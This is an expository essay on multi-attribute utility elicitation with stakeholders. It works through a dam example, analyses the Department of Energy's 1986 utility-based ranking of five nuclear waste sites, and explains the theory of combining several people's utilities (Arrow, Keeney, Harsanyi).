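# Multi-attribute utility elicitation with stakeholders in public and environmental decisions

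## How one person's values become a utility function

Multi-attribute utility elicitation turns what a person cares about into numbers, for choices in which every option is good in some respects and bad in others. A decision analyst questions the person, builds a formula from the answers and uses it to rank the options. The method belongs to decision analysis, a discipline that took shape in the 1960s, and its classic text is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Governments have used it to compare nuclear waste sites, river operations, water supplies and energy plans, often by questioning stakeholders, the people and organisations that a decision affects or that have a recognised interest in it. Giving one AI system an objective that many people share is a related problem.

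After the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required impact statements for major federal projects, modellers began predicting how such projects would affect air, water and wildlife. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, pointed out that the formal analysis usually stopped there, leaving officials to weigh the predicted benefits and harms in their heads. He argued that if there are too many facts for anyone to keep straight without a model, there are also too many trade-offs, so a model of preferences can help too.

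### Objectives and attributes

In an invented example, the manager of a river dam must choose among three operating plans, X, Y and Z. She has two objectives, to save money and to keep fish in the river. The analyst can't calculate with "keep fish in the river", so he looks for an attribute, a scale that measures how well an option meets an objective. The attributes could be dollars saved per year and adult fish returning per year. Each attribute needs a range, from the worst level under consideration to the best. Here savings range from $0 to $10 million, and returning fish from 0 to 10,000.

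The British government's 2009 manual, *Multi-criteria analysis*, recommends finding the right attributes by asking "why do you care about that?" until the person has nothing more to add. A car buyer who first names the number of safety features will probably end up naming injuries, which are what she cares about but are much harder to count. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, adds that the list should be complete, short and free of double counting, and that an objective drops out if no option affects it, however much the person cares about it. When there are many objectives, the analyst arranges them in an objectives hierarchy, a tree that breaks broad aims into specific ones. In public decisions, stakeholders often help to build it.

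### Value functions

A value function turns the levels of an attribute into strength of preference, from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. Analysts usually draw one by asking for midpoints. For the fish, the analyst asks, "For what number of fish is an increase from zero to that number worth as much to you as an increase from that number to 10,000?"

If the manager answers 4,000, that level scores 0.5. The analyst then splits the upper half in the same way, and if the manager puts the next midpoint at 6,500, that level scores 0.75. A few more questions give enough points for a curve. Her curve rises quickly and then flattens, because the first few thousand fish matter more to her than the last few thousand. The curve in Morton's worked example, about a person buying a house, bends in a similar way. A rise in price from £180,000 to £220,000 lowers the buyer's score by 50 points out of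 100, while a rise from £120,000 to £160,000 lowers it by only about 30. The dam manager values every million saved equally, so her value function for savings is a straight line.

The three plans now have scores:

| Plan | Saving per year | Returning fish per year | Score on saving | Score on fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 million | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | $0 | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | $5.5 million | 4,500 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

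The analyst should restate such numbers in words so the person can check them. Morton notes that if an intermediate location for a house scores 67 out of 100, moving there from the worst location should feel twice as good as moving from there to the best. If it doesn't, the person has to change one of their answers.

### Weights and their ranges

The two columns of scores are still in different units, which Morton compares to currencies, and weights supply the exchange rate. To set the weights, it helps to ask about specific amounts, such as how much to spend on a safety feature that saves a stated number of lives on average, because people can think about a question like that. Morton regards asking whether money matters more than fish, or more than lives, as meaningless, although people will happily answer.

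Swing weighting uses questions that people can answer. The analyst asks the manager to imagine a plan that is worst on every attribute, with no savings and no fish, and to pick the one attribute she would most like to move to its best level. She picks savings, so that swing gets 100 points. The analyst then asks how many points the swing from no fish to 10,000 is worth by comparison, and she says 80. Dividing each score by the total of 180 gives weights of about 0.56 for savings and 0.44 for fish.

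The analyst can check the 80 points with a value trade-off, which Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. If 80 points is right, the manager should be just willing to give up $8 million a year to bring back all 10,000 fish. If $8 million seems absurd to her, she and the analyst revisit the 80 points.

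The overall score is then a weighted sum, which is the additive model:

V(x) = Σ wⱼ vⱼ(xⱼ), with the weights wⱼ summing to 1.

Here xⱼ is the option's level on attribute j, vⱼ is the value function for that attribute and wⱼ is the attribute's weight. Plan X scores 0.556, Plan Z 0.550 and Plan Y 0.444.

A weight found in this way has meaning only in relation to the range of a particular swing. In an example from the British manual, a car buyer thinks price is very important in general. Price should get a low weight if the five cars on her shortlist differ by only £200, but probably a higher one if they differ by £2,000. In another example, a father choosing a toaster with his family cares most about even toasting, until his daughter points out that every toaster on their list toasts more evenly than average. The family then gives the small remaining difference in evenness half the weight of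 the £12 difference in price.

With a straight-line value function, the weight on savings must change in proportion to their range, relative to the other weights. If savings have weight w and a range of R dollars, each dollar saved adds w/R to the overall score. Suppose the analyst widens the range from $10 million to $100 million, perhaps to allow for a much more ambitious plan later. If the weight stayed the same, each dollar would add only a tenth as much. But the manager still values fish at the same number of dollars, so the weight on savings must rise tenfold relative to the weight on fish. Her 100 and 80 points become 1,000 and 80, and after rescaling to sum to 1 the weights are about 0.93 and 0.07. The fish are still worth $8 million to her, and the plans keep their order.

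If the weights are mistakenly left at 0.56 and 0.44, Plan X's overall score drops to 0.056, because its $10 million is only a tenth of the new range. Z falls to 0.275, while Y stays at 0.444 and moves from last place to first. The weights now imply that the fish are worth $80 million, although nobody has asked the manager a new question. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) warns generally that in environmental decisions, if the weights are held constant, the ranking depends on the choice of scoring scales. This is a practical danger because people in experiments adjust their weights far too little when the range changes.

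### When scores may be added

Adding up weighted scores assumes that the trade-offs a person would make among any group of attributes stay the same whatever the levels of the rest. With three or more attributes, an additive model exists only if this condition, called mutual preferential independence, holds. If the dam manager also cared about the level of the lake in summer, an additive model would require that the money she would give up for another thousand fish not depend on how full the lake is.

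The condition concerns preferences, so attributes can be correlated in the world without violating it. Cars with smarter interiors tend to cost more, as the British manual observes, yet a buyer can judge the interior without knowing the price. Wine preferences do violate it, because most people choose a main dish without looking at the wine list but want to know the dish before they choose the wine. Sometimes the analyst can repair a failure by redefining the attributes. Morton's house buyer wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, and once she has one she cares much less about the other, so the analyst can replace both with "somewhere to exercise". In other cases the person's values aren't additive. A weighted sum of length of life and quality of life would assign value to excellent health that lasts no time, which is why health economists multiply the two.

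The dam has only two attributes, so there is no third one to hold fixed, and the requirement takes another form, which Smith and Dyer (2021) call the corresponding tradeoffs condition in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*. Suppose that from some starting point the manager would give up $1 million for 1,000 more fish. If she started with more fish, she would want 1,500 for the same $1 million. If she started with more savings instead, she would give up $2 million for the 1,000. The condition requires that if she started with both the extra fish and the extra savings, she would be willing to swap exactly $2 million for 1,500 fish. Morton shows that this follows from the additive model, because writing the first three swaps as equations, adding the second to the third and subtracting the first gives the fourth.

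Smith and Dyer's main concern is the midpoint question, which depends on a further assumption that many analysts never mention. In an additive model, the midpoint is strictly the level at which the person would give up as much of some *other* attribute to get from the bottom of the range to that level as to get from there to the top. The easy wording leaves out the other attribute. To show how this can cause errors, they imagine a person who values a life as its quality, times the square root of its length, times a term for consumption. Her trade-offs pass the independence test, so a correct additive model exists, and taking logarithms gives it. If asked the easy question about quality between 0.2 and 1, she will naturally answer 0.6, but the correct midpoint for the additive model is about 0.45. An analyst who adds up curves built from the easy answers may therefore rank her options wrongly.

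Better health is worth more to this person the longer she lives, which is a problem because the easy question is safe only under difference independence, meaning that an improvement in one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer think almost nobody uses the strict wording, because it is so hard to answer. They know of only one application, and they have doubts about that one. In practice, they advise asking whether trade-offs between two attributes depend on the levels of the others, and whether the worth of an improvement in one attribute depends on the levels of the others. If either answer is yes, the simple procedure is not safe.

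Some theorists object to the idea of strength of preference because choices reveal only which option someone prefers. No choice directly reveals that she prefers one improvement twice as strongly as another. Dyer replies that, in his experience, people are quite willing to compare improvements. That is reasonable evidence that people can answer the questions, but it doesn't show that their answers are stable.

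### Utility functions and risk

Every plan so far has had a known result, so a value function has been enough. When outcomes are uncertain, the analyst needs a utility function, as Abbas explains in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*. A utility function ranks uncertain options for one person by its expected value, which is its average weighted by probability.

In a 1976 paper, Keeney asks whether people would rather have half the fish in a stream die for certain or take a gamble with a 50% chance that all of them die and a 50% chance that none do. The expected loss is the same, but Keeney expects most people to prefer the certain loss. If losing every fish has a utility of 0 and losing none has a utility of 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so a person who prefers the certain loss must assign it a utility above 0.5.

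The same goes for the dam manager, who put 4,000 fish halfway between none and 10,000 in *value*. If she would take a certain 4,000 over an even chance of none or 10,000, then 4,000 fish have a *utility* above 0.5 for her. Her value function measures how much each improvement matters to her, and her utility function also reflects her dislike of gambling. To measure utility, the analyst changes the odds of the gamble until the manager likes the gamble and the certain outcome equally. Morton warns that many people find such questions confusing and irrelevant, which is a good reason to stay with value functions when the uncertainty is small.

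Utilities over several attributes need a condition of their own. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, combines preferential independence with utility independence, under which a person's choices among gambles on one attribute don't depend on where the others are fixed. The utility function is then either additive or multiplicative, and the multiplicative form is:

1 + K·u(x) = Π (1 + K·wⱼ·uⱼ(xⱼ)), with the product taken over all the attributes.

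In this form each weight is the utility of an option that is best on one attribute and worst on all the others. If the weights, assessed one at a time, sum to 1, the additive form applies. Otherwise the analyst uses the multiplicative form, in which the constant K accounts for the difference. When the sum is below 1, K is positive, and an option that is best on every attribute is worth more than the sum of the separate swings from worst to best. K is negative when the sum is above 1, as happens when one attribute partly substitutes for another. According to the British manual, the additive model is adequate for most government work, particularly when the bottom of each scale is the minimum acceptable level.

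### Sensitivity analysis

The last step is to change the inputs and see whether the ranking changes. At the dam, the least certain input is w, the weight on cost saving; the weight on fish is 1 − w. Plan X scores (1, 0), so its value is w. Plan Y scores (0, 1), so its value is 1 − w. Plan Z scores (0.55, 0.55), so its value is 0.55 whatever the weights. X ranks first when w is above 0.55, Y when w is below 0.45, and Z in between.

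With the manager's own weight of 0.556, X scores slightly higher than Z. If she had given the fish 85 points instead of 80, w would have been 0.541 and Z would have scored highest. Nobody can tell 80 from 85 by introspection, so the analyst should tell her that X and Z are effectively tied. By her own values, the choice between them also hardly matters, because their scores differ by less than a hundredth of the scale. But she would prefer Y to Z only if she valued the full swing in fish at more than about $12 million a year, and she said $8 million.

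In Morton's house example, too, the best choice changes as the weight on closeness to the city centre rises, from a cheap, distant house to an all-rounder and then to an expensive central one. He adds that where objectives conflict there is no right answer to find, and that the aim is a considered decision. The toaster family, for example, decided against their winner, which had scored 70 out of 100, when they saw in the shop that it was too long for their small kitchen. They had not included size among their attributes, and they bought the runner-up, which had scored 61.

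The method described so far models one person's values. Keeney and Raiffa, in the preface to *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, describe their subject as individual decision making under uncertainty. An angler downstream might answer the same questions as carefully as the manager and arrive at a w of 0.3, which makes Y the best plan. A finance official might arrive at 0.7 and choose X. Each would have a coherent model. The method doesn't settle whose values the dam should follow, which the British manual calls an "ultimately political" choice, or how to combine different people's values.

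## Ranking American nuclear waste sites with the government's own values, 1986

In the early siting studies, analysts usually took the values from their client or their own team. In 1971 Mexico's Ministry of Public Works wanted to know whether to expand Mexico City's airport at Texcoco or build a new one at Zumpango, north of the city. Keeney and his colleagues built a utility function with six attributes, including cost, travel time to the airport, the number of people displaced and the number living with heavy noise. They took the preferences from ministry officials. They counted the people who lived near the runways but didn't ask them how much the noise mattered.

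A few years later Keeney and Keshavan Nair compared nine possible sites for nuclear power plants in the Pacific Northwest for a consortium of public utilities. This time the preferences came from the consultants' project team, whose members would neither run the plant nor live near it. That may be good enough for a preliminary study meant to decide which sites deserve a closer look. The US Department of Energy (1986) followed the same practice with much more at stake when it used multi-attribute utility analysis to compare five possible sites for the country's first permanent store of high-level nuclear waste.

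The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Secretary of Energy to nominate at least five sites and then recommend three of them to the President for "characterization", which meant digging shafts to the depth of the future repository and testing the rock there. The Department of Energy expected to spend more than $500 million per site, and Merkhofer and Keeney (1987), in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*, put the possible cost as high as $1 billion. The five nominated sites were Yucca Mountain in Nevada (tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash), Hanford in Washington State (basalt), Deaf Smith County in Texas and Davis Canyon in Utah (both bedded salt), and Richton Dome in Mississippi (a salt dome).

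### Why the department changed its method

The Department of Energy had already ranked the five sites once, in draft environmental assessments published in December 1984. Its staff ranked the sites on each technical guideline and then combined the rankings in three simple ways: averaging, pairwise comparison and a weighted sum. According to the department's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985), reviewers, including the National Academy of Sciences' Board on Radioactive Waste Management, criticised the first two methods for lacking firm theoretical foundations. They also said the department hadn't followed the proper procedure for the weighted sum. One problem with averaging ranks is that a site that narrowly misses first place gets the same number as one that misses it by a wide margin.

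The drafts drew more than 20,000 comments, many of them about the ranking methods. The department decided to keep the weighted sum but construct it properly, with decision analysts eliciting the attributes, utility functions and weights. It also asked the Academy's board to review the work.

The department's own siting guidelines limited its choice of weights. They required it to give "primary significance" to what happens after the repository closes. For the roughly 80 years before closure, they ranked radiological safety first, the environment, local communities and transport second, and ease and cost last.

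### What the analysts measured

The analysts built a separate objectives hierarchy for each period. The one for the period after closure had only two objectives: to minimise harm to health in the first 10,000 years and in the next 90,000. As the attribute, the analysts used the amount of radioactive material that would escape, as a multiple of the limit set by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They chose this over deaths, the natural attribute, because nobody can predict where people will live or what they will eat in 10,000 years.

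The hierarchy for the period before closure had 14 attributes:

- Eight were counts of deaths, split by cause (radiation or something else), by place (the repository or the transport routes) and by victim (workers or the public).
- Three were scales for damage to scenery, to historical sites and to wildlife.
- One was a scale for disruption to local communities. At level 0, about 2,000 newcomers spread out over a region of 100,000 people, while level 3 involves a 75 percent increase in housing.
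- Two were costs, in millions of dollars, for the repository and for transport.

The analysts didn't give injuries and illnesses their own attributes because they assumed that both would rise and fall with deaths. They checked this by greatly increasing the weight on deaths, which changed none of their conclusions.

Six panels of technical specialists supplied the facts. On the panel for the period after closure, each member gave every site a high, a best and a low score by secret ballot. The members then argued about the results until they agreed, and repeated the exercise two weeks later. They scored the sites for the expected course of events and for a list of possible disruptions, such as earthquakes, exploratory drilling by people who no longer knew the waste was there, and volcanic activity at Yucca Mountain. They put the probability of the expected course at 96 to 98 percent, depending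 on the site.

Four senior managers in the Department of Energy's waste office supplied the values by answering questions about trade-offs, and specialists scored the sites. The department kept the two groups apart, so neither knew the other's judgments when making its own. This safeguard made it hard for either group to steer the result toward a favourite site.

The separation of facts from values wasn't complete, though. On the scale for historical sites, one property of major significance counts the same as five of minor significance at every level above zero. The specialists and decision analysts who built the scale made this value judgement before the managers drew a utility curve over the levels.

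### Four managers' trade-offs

The Department of Energy reasoned that trade-offs are matters of policy and so belong to policymakers. In its 1985 paper on method, it added that settling preferences means considering "the objectives and the values of stakeholders", and assigned that task to policymakers too. The managers were therefore supposed to estimate what society would prefer rather than give their own preferences. No resident of the five states or member of an affected tribe answered the analysts' questions about trade-offs.

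For example, to learn how the managers weighed early releases against late ones, the analysts asked them to compare two imaginary sites. Site A leaks almost nothing in the first 10,000 years, but 100 times the EPA limit in the following 90,000. Site B leaks 10 times the limit in the first period and almost nothing later. The analysts presented three possible views. Someone could prefer A because the regulations emphasise the first 10,000 years, prefer B because its total release is only a tenth as large, or consider the sites equal because they leak at about the same rate per year during their worse periods.

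After a long discussion the managers adopted the third view as their base case. Since they settled on shared answers by talking, the analysts needed no formula for combining several people's utilities. They did need a utility function for each period. The managers' answers to midpoint questions had produced nearly straight lines, so the analysts used these:

u₁ = 100(1 − y₁) and u₂ = 100(1 − y₂/9)

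Here y₁ and y₂ are the releases in the two periods, as multiples of the EPA limit for the first 10,000 years. A utility of 100 means no release at all, and zero in the first period means a release exactly at the limit. Site A then has utilities of 99.99 and −1,011.11, and Site B has −900 and 99.99. If the two sites are equally good, the weights must satisfy

99.99w₁ − 1,011.11w₂ = −900w₁ + 99.99w₂

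which gives w₁ = 0.526 and w₂ = 0.474 when the weights sum to 1.

Although these weights are nearly equal, the managers' answer made an early release count ten times as much as an equal release in the later period. A release equal to the EPA limit lowers the overall utility by about 53 points if it happens in the first period and by about 5 points if it happens later. If releases stand in for deaths, a death in the distant future counts for a tenth of an earlier one. Many people would give future deaths more weight than that, and some would give them less. The order of the sites didn't change when the analysts ignored the later period or when they counted late releases the same as early ones.

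For the years before closure, the managers had to weigh deaths in one group against deaths in another, and weigh both deaths and disruption to local communities against dollars. The Department of Energy conceded that such trade-offs are hard to make and may decide the ranking. The analysts varied each trade-off to see its effect.

### The ranking

The most important value judgement for the long term was the straight-line utility function. The specialists had scored releases on a scale where every two points meant a tenfold reduction, so that they could distinguish very good sites from excellent ones. Under expected conditions they gave Hanford an 8 for the first period and a 7 for the second, and the other sites 9s and 10s. But on the straight-line function, a site that leaks a hundredth of the EPA limit has a utility of 99, and one that leaks a ten-thousandth has 99.99. The managers saw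 little practical advantage in the difference, and most of the specialists' distinctions disappeared from the utilities.

This seems reasonable in terms of deaths. The EPA estimated that a release at its limit would cause about 10 premature cancer deaths over 10,000 years for every 1,000 tonnes of waste. That is about 700 deaths for a full repository of 70,000 tonnes. On that rough conversion, expected releases would cause fewer than two deaths over 10,000 years at Hanford, and fewer than 0.1 at Davis Canyon or Richton.

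The sites differed much more before closure. Weiner and Quiggle set the department's utilities for the two periods side by side in *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*. The table combines these utilities using two illustrative weightings.

| Site | Utility after closure | Utility before closure | Overall, equal weights | Overall, 95% weight on after closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
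| Yucca Mountain | 99.98 | 75.2 | 87.6 | 98.7 |
| Richton Dome | 99.99 | 70.1 | 85.0 | 98.5 |
| Deaf Smith | 99.98 | 66.9 | 83.4 | 98.3 |
| Davis Canyon | 99.99 | 61.3 | 80.6 | 98.1 |
| Hanford | 99.76 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 97.2 |

The order of the sites is the same in the last two columns. Yucca Mountain ranks first until the period after closure gets about 99.8 percent of the weight, when Richton overtakes it. Hanford is last at every weight, because it has the lowest utility in both periods.

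Giving the period after closure 95 percent of the weight sounds like giving it "primary significance", yet the period before closure still determines the ranking. The best and worst sites are 0.23 points apart after closure and 26.7 points apart before it, so the period after closure would need more than a hundred times the weight of the earlier period for the two gaps to count equally. This is the same problem as the car buyer's £200 price difference, and the Department of Energy's staff understood it. Their *Overview of the Decision-Aiding Methodology* warned against weights that reflect "some ill-defined generic importance". But the guidelines had been written in terms of generic importance, and the analysts had to work with them.

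Before closure, the sites differed mostly in cost. According to *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986), an account of the decision in the trade newsletter The Radioactive Exchange, total costs at the cheapest and most expensive sites were more than $4 billion apart. The department explained that earlier screening had eliminated sites that were bad for safety or the environment but had not considered cost, so the remaining sites still differed mainly in cost.

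The experts were unsure about the geology. They gave Hanford between a one-in-ten and a one-in-five chance of leaking less than a salt site. On pessimistic assumptions, the salt sites could leak about a tenth of the EPA limit and the other two could reach or exceed it, though the disruptions that would cause this had probabilities of a few in a thousand at most. The Department of Energy also admitted that the effects of errors in human judgement, or of escape routes nobody had thought of, might be larger than the differences between the sites.

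The Academy's board considered the method a satisfactory aid, and agreed with the department that the decision shouldn't rest on the method alone. It mainly regretted that the department had relied on its own technical staff for the scores instead of bringing in outside experts. Weiner and Quiggle made a similar complaint, and wanted experts from the states and tribes to take part in the scoring.

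### The three sites the department chose

On 28 May 1986 Energy Secretary John Herrington announced that the President had approved Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford, which were first, third and last in the new ranking. The same sites had been the top three in the draft ranking of 1984, which the new method was supposed to improve on.

Reporters asked how the department could justify Hanford. The Radioactive Exchange pieced together the department's answer from official documents and remarks by Ben Rusche, the head of the waste office. Part of the answer was that Hanford would still perform more than 100 times better than the EPA standard required. That is a good reason to think Hanford acceptable, but it applies equally to Richton, so it isn't a reason to choose Hanford over Richton.

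The department also pointed out that Hanford ranked last before closure mainly because it was expensive, and that its guidelines gave cost the lowest priority. Without costs, the ranking becomes Hanford, Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith, Richton and Davis Canyon, and the first three are the sites the department chose.

This is the best argument for the decision, but it has a gap. Ranking cost last does not mean giving it no weight, and the department's own managers had just said how much money they would spend to avoid deaths and other harms. The department replied that cost would matter later, since it would build at a more expensive site only if the detailed studies showed that the extra money was worth spending. That makes some sense, but its analysis had also found that the sites hardly differ in long-term safety, which is the main thing the underground studies would investigate. If so, the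 studies were unlikely to justify spending billions more on Hanford, and it is hard to see why Hanford was a good place to spend at least $500 million on them.

Hanford ranked last on health and safety before closure, largely because of transport and ordinary accidents to workers. But it did best on the environment and local communities, which put it first overall when costs were left out.

The department's remaining argument was that the three best sites are not necessarily the best *set* of three, because sites in the same kind of rock may share an undiscovered flaw. Two of the top three sites in the ranking were in salt, and replacing one of them with Hanford gave three kinds of rock. Given how much the department admitted it might have missed, it was worth accepting a lower-ranked site for some diversity.

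The portfolio argument doesn't explain why Richton was dropped and Deaf Smith kept. Both sites are salt, so Yucca Mountain, Richton and Hanford would have covered the same three kinds of rock, and Richton scored at least as well as Deaf Smith in both periods. All five sites were in different hydrological settings, so that kind of diversity doesn't favour Deaf Smith either. Only the ranking without costs puts Deaf Smith ahead of Richton.

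The Department of Energy had declined to analyse combinations of sites formally, arguing that this was more difficult and that analysts rarely do it. But there are only ten ways to choose three sites out of five. To compare them formally, the department would have had to state how much it valued diversity among the sites, and whether that outweighed Hanford's disadvantages.

The analysis was useful even though the department picked the site that ranked last of the five. Outsiders could use it to see what they would have to believe to agree with the decision, which they couldn't have learned from the simple rankings of 1984. To prefer Deaf Smith to Richton, for example, they would have to care very little about the difference in cost. The department had also said in August 1985, before it had any results, that the method would not by itself determine the choice.

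A more cynical reading is that the department had already made up its mind on other grounds. It chose the same three sites before and after a complete change of method, and its official reasons are weak when taken one at a time, which gives this reading some support. But ignoring costs produces exactly these three sites, so an official who sincerely thought that cost shouldn't matter yet would also have chosen them. The analysis showed that the department's choice conflicted with the trade-offs its managers had given, but not whether the motive was politics, a strict reading of the guidelines or reluctance to abandon an announced plan.

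### Other people's values

Weiner and Quiggle replaced the department's values with those of 15 environmental studies students at Western Washington University, aged 20 to 45. They elicited the students' utility functions and weights for the preclosure attributes but kept the department's scores for the sites, so any change in the preclosure ranking came from the values and how they were elicited and combined.

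Richton came first with 71.3, followed by Deaf Smith with 70.3, Yucca Mountain with 68.0, Hanford with 57.7 and Davis Canyon with 55.8. Some of the students couldn't imagine a cost too high for a repository, and cost had far less influence on their ranking than on the managers'.

Only three students drew each utility curve, because the sessions took so long, and the group did not represent the American public. Weiner and Quiggle also ran only a base case, so their results don't show how firm the order of the top three sites is, with less than four points between them. Still, the students' values moved Yucca Mountain from first place to third. Weiner and Quiggle concluded that the ranking depends strongly on who supplies the utility functions, and that a process meant to include the public should elicit them from a representative group of citizens or stakeholders.

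I would add one thing that they didn't stress.

Yucca Mountain, Richton and Deaf Smith rank in the top three with either the managers' or the students' values, and Hanford does not. On this evidence, choosing one group's values over the other's would not have put Hanford on the list.

The Radioactive Exchange reported that Nevada filed five lawsuits on the day of the announcement and that Texas sued the next day. On the day Nevada sued, Herrington also announced that the department was indefinitely postponing its search for a second repository. He released no analysis to support that decision.

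In December 1987 Congress amended the Act and told the department to study Yucca Mountain alone. The site had ranked first in 1986, but Weiner and Quiggle noted that no methodical analysis supported the new choice, which seemed to rest on a single attribute, political feasibility. The department applied for a licence in 2008, and the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010. As of 2026, Yucca Mountain holds no waste, and the United States has no permanent repository for spent fuel from its power plants.

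## Combining several people's utilities and choosing their scales

Unlike the Department of Energy's four managers, stakeholders in a public dispute often can't agree on one set of answers through discussion. If the dam manager, the angler and the finance official each keep their own utility function, the analyst needs a rule for combining them into one.

Kirkwood (1972), in *Decision Analysis Incorporating Preferences of Groups*, an MIT thesis supervised by Keeney, introduces the problem with a host who has only one pot and must serve two guests the same drink. The first guest ranks coffee above tea and tea above hot chocolate, and the second ranks them the other way round. Tea seems a fair compromise from the rankings alone, but the first guest might be content with any of the drinks while the second strongly dislikes both tea and coffee, so the host asks for scores from 1 to 10. The first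 guest gives coffee 6, tea 4 and chocolate 3. The second gives chocolate 8, tea 7 and coffee 6. Coffee has the highest total, with 12 points against 11 for each of the others.

The host still doesn't know whether a 6 means the same to both guests. One may give a 1 to a drink he would barely accept, while the other uses 1 to 3 for drinks he would refuse. Careful questions would help, but Kirkwood thinks the host eventually has to judge for himself which scores represent the same level of preference.

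### Arrow's conditions and Keeney's

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet five conditions that look reasonable. Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, stated five corresponding conditions for combining utilities instead of rankings.

| Condition | Arrow, for rankings | Keeney, for utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | With at least two people and three options, the rule gives a group ranking for every possible set of individual rankings | With at least two people and two options, the rule gives group utilities for every possible set of individual utilities |
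| 2. Response to support | If the group prefers *a* to *b*, it still does when *a* rises in some people's rankings and nothing else changes | If the group prefers *a* to *b*, it still does when *a*'s utility rises for some people and nothing else changes |
| 3. Dropping an option | The group's ranking of the remaining options stays the same | The group's utilities for the remaining options stay the same, apart from the choice of zero and unit |
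| 4. No imposed result | For any *a* and *b*, some set of rankings makes the group prefer *a* | For any *a* and *b*, some set of utilities makes the group prefer *a* |
| 5. No dictator | Nobody's preference for *a* over *b* always decides the matter regardless of the others | Nobody's preference for *a* over *b* always decides the matter regardless of the others |

An example from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows how combining rankings can fail. One person ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c*, another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, and a third ranks them *c*, *a*, *b*. Two of the three prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*, so majority voting produces a cycle. It would help to know who cares most, but the only hint in a ranking is the number of options a person puts between *a* and *b*. Under condition 3, the rule can't use that number, because it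 changes when an option in between is removed.

Utilities express strength of preference, and removing an option doesn't change the utilities of the others, so a rule can meet Condition 3 and still use the information it needs. Keeney shows that when outcomes are certain, a group function meets all five of his conditions as long as it never falls when one person's utility rises and it responds to at least two people. Many functions do this, including some that most people would think unfair. For example, a rule that counts one person's utility 99 times as much as another's passes the fifth condition, because the second person still gets their way when the first is almost indifferent. *A Note on a Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility* (2012) therefore proposes stronger versions of this condition that limit how much influence any one person can have.

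This way around Arrow's result depends on interpersonal comparison, which means judging whether a gain to one person matters more than, less than or as much as a gain to another. Utility functions alone don't provide this comparison, because their zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. Keeney credits the economist Amartya Sen with showing that without such comparisons, no rule of this kind can work for every possible set of preferences.

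### Why the utilities are added

When outcomes are uncertain, the only possible function is a sum. The economist John Harsanyi proved this in 1955 from three assumptions: each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the group does too, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every person is.

For two people the argument takes only a few lines. Let f(u₁, u₂) be the group's utility when the two people have utilities u₁ and u₂, with f(0, 0) = 0. Suppose that a gamble gives them (u₁, u₂) with probability p and (0, 0) otherwise. Its expected utility is pu₁ for the first person, pu₂ for the second and p·f(u₁, u₂) for the group. Both people are indifferent between this gamble and a certain option worth (pu₁, pu₂), so the group must be indifferent as well:

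f(pu₁, pu₂) = p·f(u₁, u₂)

Now take an even chance of (u₁, 0) or (0, u₂). The two people's expected utilities are u₁/2 and u₂/2, so by the same reasoning

f(u₁/2, u₂/2) = ½f(u₁, 0) + ½f(0, u₂)

The first equation turns the left side into ½f(u₁, u₂). It also turns f(u₁, 0) into u₁·f(1, 0), and f(0, u₂) into u₂·f(0, 1). Doubling both sides gives

f(u₁, u₂) = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂, where k₁ = f(1, 0) and k₂ = f(0, 1)

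For any number of people, the group utility function is u = Σ kᵢuᵢ, where the kᵢ are the scaling constants. Keeney's second condition keeps them from being negative, and the fourth and fifth make at least two of them positive. If the group's utility is 1 when everyone's utility is 1, the constants sum to 1.

In the 1975 paper, Keeney explains that the sum comes mainly from the prior assumption that only each person's expected utility matters to the group. Anyone who objects to the sum therefore has most reason to question that assumption. The abstract of the version published in 1976 is less clear about this, presenting the sum as a consequence of the five conditions.

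Disagreement about probabilities is also a problem. In a working paper, Keeney (1974) considered only groups whose members agree on probabilities. He called the case where they disagree important, but wrote that he would "simply skip" it. This is a serious limit in a dispute over nuclear waste, where people may disagree about the chance of a leak as well as about how bad one would be.

### The fairness objection

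Keeney gives an example that tests the assumption behind summing people's utilities. Under option A, a coin toss decides which of two people gets a utility of 1, and the other gets 0. Under option B, the coin decides whether both get 1 or both get 0. Each person has an expected utility of 0.5 either way, so any sum of their utilities has the same expected value under A and B. Yet a group might reasonably prefer B because both people always get the same outcome. Kirkwood is less sure which is better, since A guarantees that one person does well, but he expects many decision makers to see a difference.

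Keeney and Kirkwood (1975), in *Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions*, examined which forms of group function follow from which conditions, and which conditions suit which kinds of group decision. The more flexible form needs two conditions, which Keeney's working paper sets out. If an option affects only one person, the group follows that person's expected utility. If two options differ only in how they affect two people, those two people's utilities settle the choice, whatever the fixed level of everyone else's. The group function is then either the sum or a product:

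1 + K·u = Π (1 + K·kᵢ·uᵢ), with the product taken over all the people

This has the same shape as the multiplicative formula for one person's attributes, and it likewise reduces to the sum when the scaling constants add up to 1. If two people have constants of 0.4 each, K is 1.25 and the formula becomes

u = 0.4u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂

The last term adds to the group's score when both people do well. Option A now scores 0.4 and option B scores 0.5, so the group prefers that the two people win or lose together. With constants of 0.6 each, the last term would be −0.2u₁u₂ and A would score 0.6, so the group would prefer to guarantee one winner.

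Anyone who adopts the product for the sake of fairness has to accept that the group will sometimes choose an option that every member likes less. If option A is improved slightly, so that the loser of the coin toss gets 0.1 instead of 0, each person's expected utility rises to 0.55 and both now prefer A to B. But with constants of 0.4, the improved A scores only 0.46, so the group picks B.

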